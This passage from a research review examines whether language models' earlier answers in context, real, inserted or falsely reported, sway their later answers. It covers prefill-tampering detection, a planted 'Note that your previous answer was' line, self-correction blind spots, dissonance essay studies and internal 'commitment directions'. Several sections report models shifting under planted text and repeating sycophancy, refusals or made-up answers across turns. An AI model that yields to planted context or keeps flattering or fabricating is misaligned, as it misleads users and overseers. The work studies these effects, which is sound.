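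Two recent experiments tested whether models notice changes to their own answers. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested a very crude change. While 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 percent of replies remarked on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1 percent mentioned a substitution. Replies that tried to explain the word usually gave an innocent cause, such as a typing error. Gemma 3 27B attributed "scarf" to an attempt to be playful.

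Cetoli found that the swaps still raised surprisal in all 19 models. Surprisal is high when a model writes tokens to which it gave a low probability. Between 62 and 97 percent of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an insertion was harmless just because the model didn't mention it. But replacing "the" with "scarf" is much stranger than replacing Yes with No, and Cetoli tested no frontier models.

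In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used insertions much closer to those in a questionnaire experiment. They asked eight models about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer to all seven wordings. They then inserted an earlier answer stating the opposite preference and asked the model for one final answer. In other versions, they inserted the start of the model's reasoning or of its reply.

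Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether someone had tampered with its text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 9 percent of the inserted earlier answers and 35 percent of the inserted reasoning, and never reported tampering when there was none. Four of the eight models detected almost nothing. Detection was much better when the researchers explained the tampering in more detail or let the model reason about it, so these figures are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the models can detect.

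Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference after about a third of the inserted answers, usually without identifying the answer as inserted. In the other two thirds of cases, it kept the inserted answer, even though it had given the opposite answer to all seven wordings of the question in separate conversations. Some of this may be politeness, since asking for a "final answer" invites a model to confirm its previous one. Still, a single inserted answer can override a preference that looks completely stable across separate conversations, at least when little depends on the choice.

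A model that returns to its usual preference may have detected something wrong with the inserted text, or its disposition may simply have been strong enough to override the text. One comparison favours the second explanation. When another model reworded the inserted text, the Claude models became much better at identifying it as inserted, but were hardly any more likely to return to their usual answer.

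## Whether it matters that the earlier answer was the model's own

In most experiments with inserted answers, the inserted text appears in the model's own turns. To test whether that matters, a researcher can present the same text as the model's own answer in one version and as someone else's in another. If later answers shift equally in both versions, the text has the same influence that anything in the context might have. If they shift more when the text is presented as the model's own, the effect looks more like commitment.

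Character inference might still be the explanation, because it would also give the model's own answers more weight than another speaker's. The two explanations make the most different predictions when someone merely tells a model that it gave an answer.

### Showing a model its first answer or hiding it

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked language models for the latitudes of cities. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the model chose correctly about three quarters of the time.

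The researchers recorded each answer and the model's confidence in it. They calculated confidence from the logits, the raw scores used to compute token probabilities, and rescaled it to match how often the model was right. They then asked the model for a final answer. In half of the trials, the conversation included the model's first answer. In the other half, they replaced that answer with "xx".

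The second message also mentioned another, made-up language model and gave its accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 percent. This adviser's answer matched the first answer, differed from it, or was hidden from the model.

| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
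| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12 percent is an estimate from the averages. The first row is the closest to a questionnaire, where nobody offers advice. The model switched about one time in eight when its first answer was hidden, because the software drew answers at random and the prompt had changed slightly. It never switched when it could see that answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer added no information about the city.

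Showing the first answer also lowered the average rate of switching in other models, by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 in GPT-4o and 24.5 in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Psychologists call this effect a choice-supportive bias. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for it and concluded that models acting as evaluators can have it.

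### Copying, or a second opinion

The model might have repeated the letter without considering the question. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, but changed its answer only 8.8 percent of the time when it saw its real one. So it takes the question into account, at least when the question is trivial. It could still copy when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

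Text in the context might also outweigh what the model learned in training. The researchers tested this by inventing cities and listing 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so everything the model needed was in its context. Showing the model its first answer still roughly halved how often it switched answers, from 33.2 to 17.2 percent.

Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the answer it could see came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared: the model switched 33.2 percent of the time with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

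This is the clearest evidence that authorship can matter, but authorship wasn't all that changed in the comparison. The message also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, with no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The model could therefore also be treating its visible answer as a second opinion from a source that is usually right.

Suppose the model is 75 percent confident in b, and an independent source that is right 75 percent of the time also picks b. The model's confidence should then rise to 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²), or 90 percent. Its own earlier answer isn't independent, because it came from the same knowledge, so counting it this way is a mistake. But the answer raised confidence by about as much as independent agreement should. When the first answer was hidden, agreement from the fictitious adviser, whose stated accuracy averaged 75 percent, raised confidence by an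 estimated 0.17, and the model's own visible answer raised it by 0.21.

Kumaran and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence behind it. Repeating the comparison with another model whose stated accuracy is 75 percent would help show whether the label "your answer" has any further effect.

### Too much weight on disagreement

The same model that clung to its own answer also overreacted when the adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal observer, who combines the initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy by Bayes' theorem. If the model is 80 percent confident in b and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy picks a, the ideal confidence in b is

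0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When the model's first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to 0.37 and it would switch answers. Agreement moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. An ideal observer would have ignored an adviser with 50 percent accuracy, which the message described as chance level, but that adviser still changed most of the answers in which the model had less than 77 percent confidence.

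Disagreement swayed the model less when it could see its own answer, but the model still gave it about twice as much weight as it should have. Seeing the answer made little difference for GPT-4o, which switched after disagreement 83.8 percent of the time with its answer visible and 87.9 percent with it hidden. This fits Wu's finding that most models abandon a choice when the user objects, even when they can see their own reasons for it. A model can evidently stick to its earlier answer when nobody objects and give way as soon as somebody does. Nobody objects on a questionnaire, so the tendency to stick to earlier answers is more relevant there.

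### Telling a model what it answered before

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used questions closer to those in a test of character. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded where each model usually placed itself on a seven-point scale between two options. They then presented each dilemma again with a line that falsely reported a different position as the previous answer of the model, the user, or another AI. They counted a model as adopting the reported position if it gave that position a higher probability than its usual position.

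| Model | "Previous answer" of the model | Of the user | Of another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models were much less suggestible, adopting a position described as their own between 12 percent (GPT-5.4) and 42 percent (Qwen-3.7-Max) of the time. The gap between that rate and the rate for a position described as another AI's ranged from 5 points in GPT-5.4 to 27 in Qwen-3.7-Max. Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models, which is only roughly right, because DeepSeek-V3.2 came out after Phi-4, one of the models they count as newer.

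If sycophancy were the main cause, a position credited to the user should have had the most influence. In GPT-4o, it had about half as much influence as one credited to the model. But the researchers had only told GPT-4o that it had taken the planted position. It had not done so in that conversation, and usually not in any other. The idea that a model is bound by positions it has taken doesn't easily explain an effect this large without any earlier answer. The effect is easier to explain if the model accepts the report as evidence about itself. GPT-4o might also have taken the report as a hint about what to answer.

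The effect depended on the exact wording, though not in every model. The line began "Note that your previous answer was", and Wang and Koch tested "Note that" and "your" separately on 20 dilemmas with four models. Pooling the models, they conclude that "your" accounts for the effect, but the models differed. GPT-4o adopted the planted position 81 percent of the time with both elements, 24 percent with only "your", 13 percent with only "Note that" and 11 percent with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough to produce the effect. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded about equally to all four versions.

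Wang and Koch also argue that models go on to defend the planted position. After each success, they repeated the line and added an argument for the model's usual answer. Seven of the eight models still favoured the planted position in 26 to 47 percent of cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86 percent. Wang and Koch compare this to human commitment. But they describe the second prompt as an independent call that restates the dilemma and the planted position, so the model apparently had no record of having adopted it. They more likely measured how often the planted line outweighed a counterargument on dilemmas where it had already worked. This would also explain why GPT-4o persisted in about 24 percent of cases whether the line was attributed to the model, the user or another AI.

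### The same mistake in the model's turn or the user's

Whether text counts as the model's own can also depend on where it appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and the text continues "The answer is 3." The model corrected those words when they were in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting them when they were in its own.

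Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the proportion by which accuracy falls when the mistake moves from the user's turn to the model's. A model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's mistake, and 40 percent after the same mistake in its own reply, has a blind spot of 50 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. It was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and small or negative for most reasoning models.

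The models clearly had the knowledge to correct these mistakes, so something about the position of the text was stopping them. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, which would be surprising if the models had been defending their answers. Tsui points instead to training data. In ordinary fine-tuning sets, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that signal a correction, while data from reasoning models contains dozens or hundreds per example. A model trained on few examples of an assistant correcting itself has little basis for predicting a correction. Further training on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced one small Llama model's blind spot by 76 percent.

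Tsui attributes the effect to conversational role rather than authorship. When a mistake is in the user's message, the model responds in a new turn, where it can naturally comment on the mistake, whereas a mistake in the model's reply leaves the model in the middle of an answer. A questionnaire is more like the first case in this respect, because each item gives the model a new turn.

### Reviewing work in the same conversation and in a fresh one

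If models overlook mistakes in their own turns, they should catch more of them when they review the work in a fresh context, where it looks like someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted five errors in each and had the same model look for them under four conditions.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 |
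|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Fresh context with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Fresh context with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 is a standard score that combines the two middle columns. A review in a fresh context had a significantly higher F1 than a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004), but not a significantly higher F1 than a single review in the same conversation (p = 0.26).

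An earlier version of the paper reported that the fresh review beat all three alternatives. Song later re-examined the records and found that 92 percent of the descriptions in one same-conversation run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Because Song could not confirm that the model had produced the descriptions, the current version excludes that run. Without it, the fresh review no longer shows an advantage over a single review.

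The single review in the same conversation found slightly more errors than the review in a fresh context, and it reported more problems overall (5.6 per piece, compared with 4.5). We would expect the opposite if models went easy on their own work. This doesn't contradict Tsui, because criticism is the expected reply when a user asks for errors, whereas Tsui's models had to interrupt themselves unprompted. Song's errors were also planted rather than made by the model.

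The poor second review is more interesting, because the model could see its first review when it wrote the second. That might have made it less likely to reconsider what it had said, or, as Song suspects, it might have padded its list with weaker objections. The comparison is also complicated because the reviews in the original conversation were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and the scoring program matched both against Korean descriptions of the errors.

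### Essays about Putin

The best-known claim that language models show something like human commitment comes from Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They adapted the essay-writing experiments that psychologists use to study cognitive dissonance. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then told it to disregard the essay and give its true opinion of Putin by answering four questions on seven-point scales.

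The essays had a very large effect. Lehr and colleagues report it as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The essays in favour of Putin had a d of 2.16 and the essays against him had a d of 1.80, each compared with the essays on statistics.

The four ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, which the researchers describe as acceptable reliability. However, each run counted as a respondent, and the ratings differed between runs mainly because of the type of essay, which accounts for about 71 percent of the variance in the combined rating. An alpha this high would normally suggest a consistent opinion of Putin, but here it came largely from the essays the model had written minutes earlier.

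Lehr and colleagues recognized that any text praising Putin might make later text more favourable to him. In people, dissonance effects are stronger when the person feels free to refuse, so their second study, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In half of the prompts, they told it that it could choose freely which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, they ordered it to write one.

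| Comparison | Effect without choice (d) | Effect with apparent choice (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Putin and control essay | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Essay against Putin and control essay | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| Essay for and essay against | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Choice clearly added to the effect. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the result.

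But about three quarters of the effect occurred even when GPT-4o was told which essay to write. On the study's standardized scale, an essay in favour of Putin raised his rating by 0.95 without choice and 1.24 with it, while an essay against him lowered it by 0.81 without choice and 1.09 with it. The researchers also call the effects enormous by human standards, which is misleading because people's opinions of a politician vary widely, whereas runs of one model vary little. Dividing by the spread between runs can therefore produce a huge effect size (d) from a modest change.

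In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), Lehr accepts that favourable text in the context would lead to more favourable text later, but argues that this cannot explain why choice matters. "Nothing in the literature says this should be happening," Lehr told Harvard. Character inference is one possible explanation. Someone who praises Putin when free to criticize him probably likes him more than someone who praises him under orders. A model that infers its character from the transcript would take that difference into account, much as outside observers did in Bem's version of the dull-task experiment. It would not need to be committed to its earlier answer or uncomfortable about inconsistency.

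### The objection and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that context is part of how a model works, not a rival hypothesis, because all earlier text affects the model through it. They also argued that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. To show this, they repeated the first Putin study three times, varying who wrote the essay. They used the chat interface, then the programming interface, and then a single block of text with labels for the model and the user. Ratings of Putin followed the essay each time, even when the user had supplied it.

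That is good evidence that an essay can affect the model even if the model didn't write it. It is weaker evidence that authorship makes no difference, because the essay could have a larger effect in one case than in the other. Cummins and colleagues also did not repeat the study of choice, so the strongest part of the original argument still stands. They would attribute the effect of choice to the model's general sensitivity to wording. That explanation is plausible given what happened when Wang and Koch removed "Note that", but Cummins and colleagues did not test it.

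In *Reply to Cummins et al*, the original team (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human, since they had claimed only that it mimics dissonance. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. GPT-4o wrote every essay in the study that tested the effect of choice, so that study cannot show whether authorship matters, while the critics' experiments varied authorship but not choice.

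### Why a letter and an essay give different results

Crediting an answer to another model removed its influence in the latitude experiment, but an essay credited to the user still had plenty of influence. The most obvious reason is that an essay contains arguments, facts and a tone, which can influence later text whoever wrote them. The letter b conveys only a verdict, so its influence depends almost entirely on whose verdict it is. Authorship could add the same amount of influence in both experiments but be easy to overlook in the essay experiment, because the essay's content has influence too.

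The effect of authorship also depends on who the other author is. Kumaran and colleagues used an unknown model, which gave Gemma little reason to favor that model's answer. Cummins and colleagues used the user, whose essay might also have shown what the user wanted to hear. Sycophancy could then have made up for any influence the essay lost by not being the model's own. In the moral dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted an answer attributed to the user far more often than one attributed to another AI, which supports this explanation.

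The models also had different tasks afterwards.

| Experiment | Earlier text | Other author | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | One letter | Another model | Answered the same question again |
| Wang and Koch | A position on a scale | The user or another AI | Answered the question the position was about |
| Tsui | A mistaken answer or solution | The user | Continued or corrected it |
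| Cummins and colleagues | An essay | The user | Answered new questions |

Keeping an answer differs from changing an attitude. A model asked for a final answer to a question it has already answered can stay consistent by repeating a letter, whereas one that has written an essay and must then rate Putin's economic record has to work out which rating would fit. On a questionnaire, the earlier text is as short as in the latitude experiment, but the next question is new, as in the Putin studies. None of the four experiments varied authorship with both a short earlier text and a new question.

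If a short answer influences a model mainly as someone's judgment, authorship should make more difference on a questionnaire than it did with the essays. The difference could be large in GPT-4o, but it would probably be hard to detect in GPT-5.4, which adopted a position credited to itself only 5 points more often than one credited to another AI.

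## What happens inside the network

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a one-word answer affects the answer to a new question in 22 open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect and change. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen are instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions), and three are base models.

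### Two transcripts that differ in one word

Armstrong chose 120 subjects in four categories (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each category. For chess, the questions include whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong asked the questions about each subject in pairs, using every pair in both orders, which makes 30 ordered pairs per subject and 3,600 in all. Armstrong told the model to answer in one word, as if it were a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

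For each pair, Armstrong inserted Yes as the first answer in one transcript and No in the other. Everything else was identical, so any later difference must come from that one token. The coupling is

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | Yes to q₁) − ℓ(q₂ | No to q₁)

where ℓ is the log-odds of Yes on the second question. If κ is positive for the sport and hobby questions, the model is more likely to call chess a hobby after a Yes on whether it is a sport than after a No. If κ is negative, it is less likely to.

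Switching the first answer moved the probability of Yes on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B. But in about two thirds of the pairs tested in the instruction-tuned models, the model assigned at least 99 percent probability to one answer when given the second question alone. On those pairs, even a large effect of the first answer would rarely change the answer a user sees.

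### The direction an answer leaves behind

A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong recorded the state at the first answer, once for Yes and once for No, and subtracted one from the other:

d(q) = h(Yes; q) − h(No; q)

Armstrong calls this difference the question's commitment direction. In a toy network with two numbers per token, the state might be (5, 2) after a Yes to "Is chess a sport?" and (1, 1) after a No, so the direction would be (4, 1). The calculation doesn't use the second question.

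The question about chess as a hobby has its own direction. Armstrong compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model, and was generally higher in larger models. Armstrong used half of the subjects to choose the layer and the other half to test the prediction. Similar wording alone could produce such a correlation, but the correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after an adjustment for the similarity of the wording and of the internal states before the answer.

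The directions are also similar, so Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction per layer. He removed this direction by setting every state's position along it to a typical value. In the toy network, if the shared direction were the first number and its typical value were 3, the states (5, 2) and (1, 1) would become (3, 2) and (3, 1). Removing the shared direction from a band of layers left at most 17 percent of the coupling in any model, at any level of confidence, while removing a random direction left at least 75 percent in the instruction-tuned models.

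The coupling clearly depends on this direction, but that doesn't show that the direction represents commitment. It is the average difference between having just written Yes and having just written No. Without information about which word it wrote, a network can hardly respond to that difference, whether the response comes from commitment or from character inference. Armstrong also did not include a version in which the user or another model gave the first answer, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

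Text from other people can also affect a model's answers through a simple internal signal. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) added misleading arguments to multiple-choice questions and traced their effect to a few attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and the misleading text redirects them to the wrong one. In Armstrong's three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten heads likewise carried all of the coupling, but in the two largest models the top ten carried only 28 and 40 percent. Neither study tested whether a model's own answer and someone else's argument use the same pathway, which would be an internal version of the authorship test.

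### When a Yes makes the next Yes less likely

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling, so an inserted Yes usually made the next Yes less likely. If these models simply favored answers that agreed with their earlier ones, most couplings would be positive. More than half of the pairs had positive coupling in each of the three base models. Across all the models, the share ranged from 12 percent in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to 100 percent in Qwen3-0.6B.

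The additional training is probably responsible. The share fell from 93 percent in the base version of Mistral-7B to 48 percent in the instruction-tuned version, from 63 to 44 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74 to 52 percent in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where the share was 12 percent, is a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B.

The instructions matter too. Armstrong gave six models a second prompt, which described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

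| Model | Positive coupling, survey respondent | Positive coupling, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 59% |

Kang also tested the model in the first row and found one pair of questions on which the survey role had an equally large effect. With a direct instruction, the two answers differed about equally often in both orders. When the model answered as a survey respondent, they always differed in one order and never in the other.

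Some negative coupling is just good logic. A model that has called a tomato a fruit should be less inclined to call it a vegetable, and one that thinks most bankers are overpaid may be less inclined to think them honest. As with reverse-keyed items, repeating the word Yes is different from repeating a stance. But Armstrong's questions don't conflict often enough for this to be the main explanation. Even on a generous count, only about 16 of the 60 pairings of questions pull against each other, or 27 percent, whereas 88 percent of the pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were not positive. The logic also stays the same when the system prompt changes. (Under the assistant prompt, only 19 percent of that model's pairs were not positive, which logic could explain.)

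A logical conflict depends on both questions, but Armstrong concludes that the sign of the coupling depends mainly on the second. The same push along the shared direction made Yes more likely on some second questions and less likely on others. The size of this response correlated with coupling at 0.40 or more in 19 of the 20 models where Armstrong measured it. How far the first answer moved the state along that direction hardly mattered. The pairing probably still matters somewhat, because responses measured with other first questions predicted the coupling less well (correlations of 0.17 to 0.71).

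Another possibility is a contrast effect, in which asking one question first widens the gap between the answers. According to *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), the survey researchers Schuman and Presser distinguished this from a consistency effect. For example, thinking about an honest politician might make the next one look worse. But both politicians are judged by the same standard, whereas each of Armstrong's pairs involves two standards for a single subject. It is hard to see why calling teachers competent would make them look dishonest by comparison. Contrast was a better explanation for Temkit's long runs of bad code.

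A third possibility is that the model habitually varies its answers. People rarely say Yes to every question on a survey, so a model playing a survey respondent might avoid doing so. That would explain why the role matters. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a possible mechanism in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where some attention heads make a word less likely to be repeated. These heads may have developed to counteract others that copy too readily.

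Armstrong's measurements of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 fit this idea quite well. With the survey prompt, ten heads carried all of the model's coupling, which was mostly negative. With the assistant prompt, the coupling was mostly positive, and the same ten heads carried −70 percent of it. They apparently still made a repeated Yes less likely, but the rest of the network outweighed them. Armstrong describes this as the model reading its earlier answer with the opposite sign. The heads might instead discourage repetition equally under both prompts and be outweighed only under the assistant prompt, though nobody has tested this.

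Negative coupling makes a model's answers look less coherent on items keyed in the same direction. If such a model still gives twenty matching answers about honesty in one conversation, its earlier answers can't have produced the match. However, a weaker pull toward agreement may exist alongside the push against repetition. Even in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, pairs with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling (a rank correlation of 0.54), and a push that lowered every coupling by the same amount would not change that correlation.

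### Many answers that fit one persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a strong pull toward agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, although the same model had positive coupling on only 19 percent of Armstrong's pairs in the survey role. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, after inserting up to 128 earlier answers that all fit one persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. Yes fit the persona for half of the statements and No for the other half, so the model could not match the persona by repeating one word. As the number of inserted answers grew, the model began to answer as the persona would, slowly at first and then quite suddenly.

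Bigelow and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference about which persona is speaking, which is a mathematical version of the character-inference account. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the model's tendency before it has seen any answers, N is the number of earlier answers, γ is their weight, and α makes each additional answer count for less. The last term represents steering, where the researcher adds a direction associated with the persona to the model's internal state. In that term, m is the strength of the steering, and a is the model's sensitivity to it.

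Suppose, using invented values, that b is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The probability of an answer that fits the persona starts at 2 percent, then rises to 12 percent after four earlier answers, 50 percent after 16 and 88 percent after 36. With steering that adds 1 to the log-odds, the probability reaches 50 percent after nine answers instead of 16. With fitted values, the formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98.

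The formula has separate terms for disposition and self-consistency pressure. In a fresh context N is zero, so without steering only b is left. But this separation comes from transcripts that a real questionnaire run would rarely produce. The researchers inserted only answers that fit the persona, and the model would normally reject most of the personas.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A single Yes to a question about chess is almost no evidence about who is speaking, so a habit such as varying the answers could easily outweigh it. A values questionnaire probably gives stronger evidence than that, because its questions are more revealing than Armstrong's, but weaker evidence than the fifty callous answers Bigelow and colleagues inserted, because its answers are seldom as one-sided.

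### Habits that last through a conversation

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether models that refuse a request, flatter the user or make something up tend to do it again on the next turn. For refusals, their measure was the probability that a model refuses after refusing plus the probability that it complies after complying. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. Across three open-weight models and six sets of questions, the average was 1.31, with the highest values, 1.57 and 1.59, for refusals.

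But the researchers had arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. A model that refuses two similar requests in a row may have judged each on its own merits, so a hidden trait can look like copying. When the researchers shuffled the topics, most of the persistence disappeared. They conclude that history matters less when the topic keeps changing, but shuffling also meant that neighbouring questions no longer called for the same response, which could also explain the drop.

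A follow-up with Llama-3.1-8B controlled for the question by comparing responses to the same question after different behaviour on the previous turn. The sums were only 1.17 and 1.05 for refusals, and 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the follow-up covered one model and only questions that had drawn both kinds of response. Still, much of the apparent persistence in refusals probably came from the questions.

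Simhi and colleagues also compared the model's average internal states with and without each behaviour. The wider the angle between them, the more the behaviour persisted (a rank correlation of 0.78), which they describe as a geometric trap. Shuffling the topics weakened the persistence but left the angles about the same, so a wide angle alone is not enough to make a behaviour persist. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 for false answers and sycophancy, but the researchers could not examine those models' internal states.

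In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention, the weight a network gives to each earlier token, in agents, which are models that carry out a task step by step. As a task went on, the agents' attention to their own earlier replies increased, while their attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. Each token attended especially to tokens in roughly the same position in earlier replies. On a questionnaire with one-word replies, those would be the earlier Yeses and Nos.

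Periodically deleting most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9, even though the deletions also removed useful information. But attention only shows which tokens a network draws on. Armstrong's negative couplings show that a network can draw on an earlier answer and then give the opposite one.

### Removing the direction as a measuring tool

A researcher could use Armstrong's method to test whether a questionnaire profile depends on earlier answers. They would run the whole questionnaire in one conversation with the shared direction removed, then check whether the answers were still consistent with each other. Unlike asking each question in a separate conversation, this would keep all the questions in the context, so the model could still detect that it was taking a personality test.

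The main difficulty with removing the direction is the side effects. Armstrong first removed it at every token, which made Gemma-2-27B about 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Most of the damage came from changing the first token, which many models attend to heavily whatever it is. When Armstrong left that token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3 percent in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10 percent in Gemma-2-27B.

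Even then, removing the direction changed some answers to questions asked on their own. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90 percent of their answers to these questions, but Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78 percent, Qwen3-4B 66 percent and Qwen3-1.7B 60 percent. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer Yes or No. Removing it can therefore weaken a disposition as well as the influence of earlier answers. If a profile became less coherent, the researcher would have to check the model's answers in fresh contexts to find out which was responsible.

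The meaning of an internal direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After they replayed a conversation in which the model appeared to endorse the spiritual power of chakras, the direction ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, though it still worked for general science questions. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that the answer a model is about to give can be read from its internal state, but that the direction used to read it varies between conditions. Armstrong measured the commitment direction after a single question, and it may not mean the same thing after thirty questions.

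Lampinen and colleagues found more encouraging evidence about inserted answers, which Armstrong used throughout. When the topic was machine consciousness, replaying someone else's conversation changed Gemma's internal states much as its own conversation did. In another script, two copies of a language model argued over whether they were conscious, and the internal states switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, which fits character inference better than commitment to earlier statements.

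Armstrong tested removal only on pairs of everyday questions with one-word answers, so nobody yet knows how it would affect a full questionnaire about values. Removal also requires access to the network's internal states. Outside researchers don't have that access for models such as Claude and GPT-6, but they can ask those models each question in a separate conversation.

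## Coherence that survives separate conversations

Asking each question in a fresh context removes the model's earlier answers, so any remaining agreement must come from somewhere else. But agreement can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In the white-lie example, the model might say No every time a researcher asks about the unwanted present. It might also say No about the layoffs in conversations that never mention a present. And it might refuse when a manager asks it to draft a cheerful memo that hides the layoffs.

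Giving the same answer to the same question is the easiest of these kinds of coherence to find. When Sandhan and colleagues asked each personality item in a separate conversation, the models they tested usually repeated their ratings. But a model with an arbitrary fixed rating for every item would repeat all of them. Answers to different questions also have to fit together before they look like a character, and they have to match what the model does to matter in practice.

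### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether 23 models' answers to different questions fit together. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating Earth. They showed a model two events at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the two options, and in most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They sampled every choice independently, so the model never had its earlier choices in its context.

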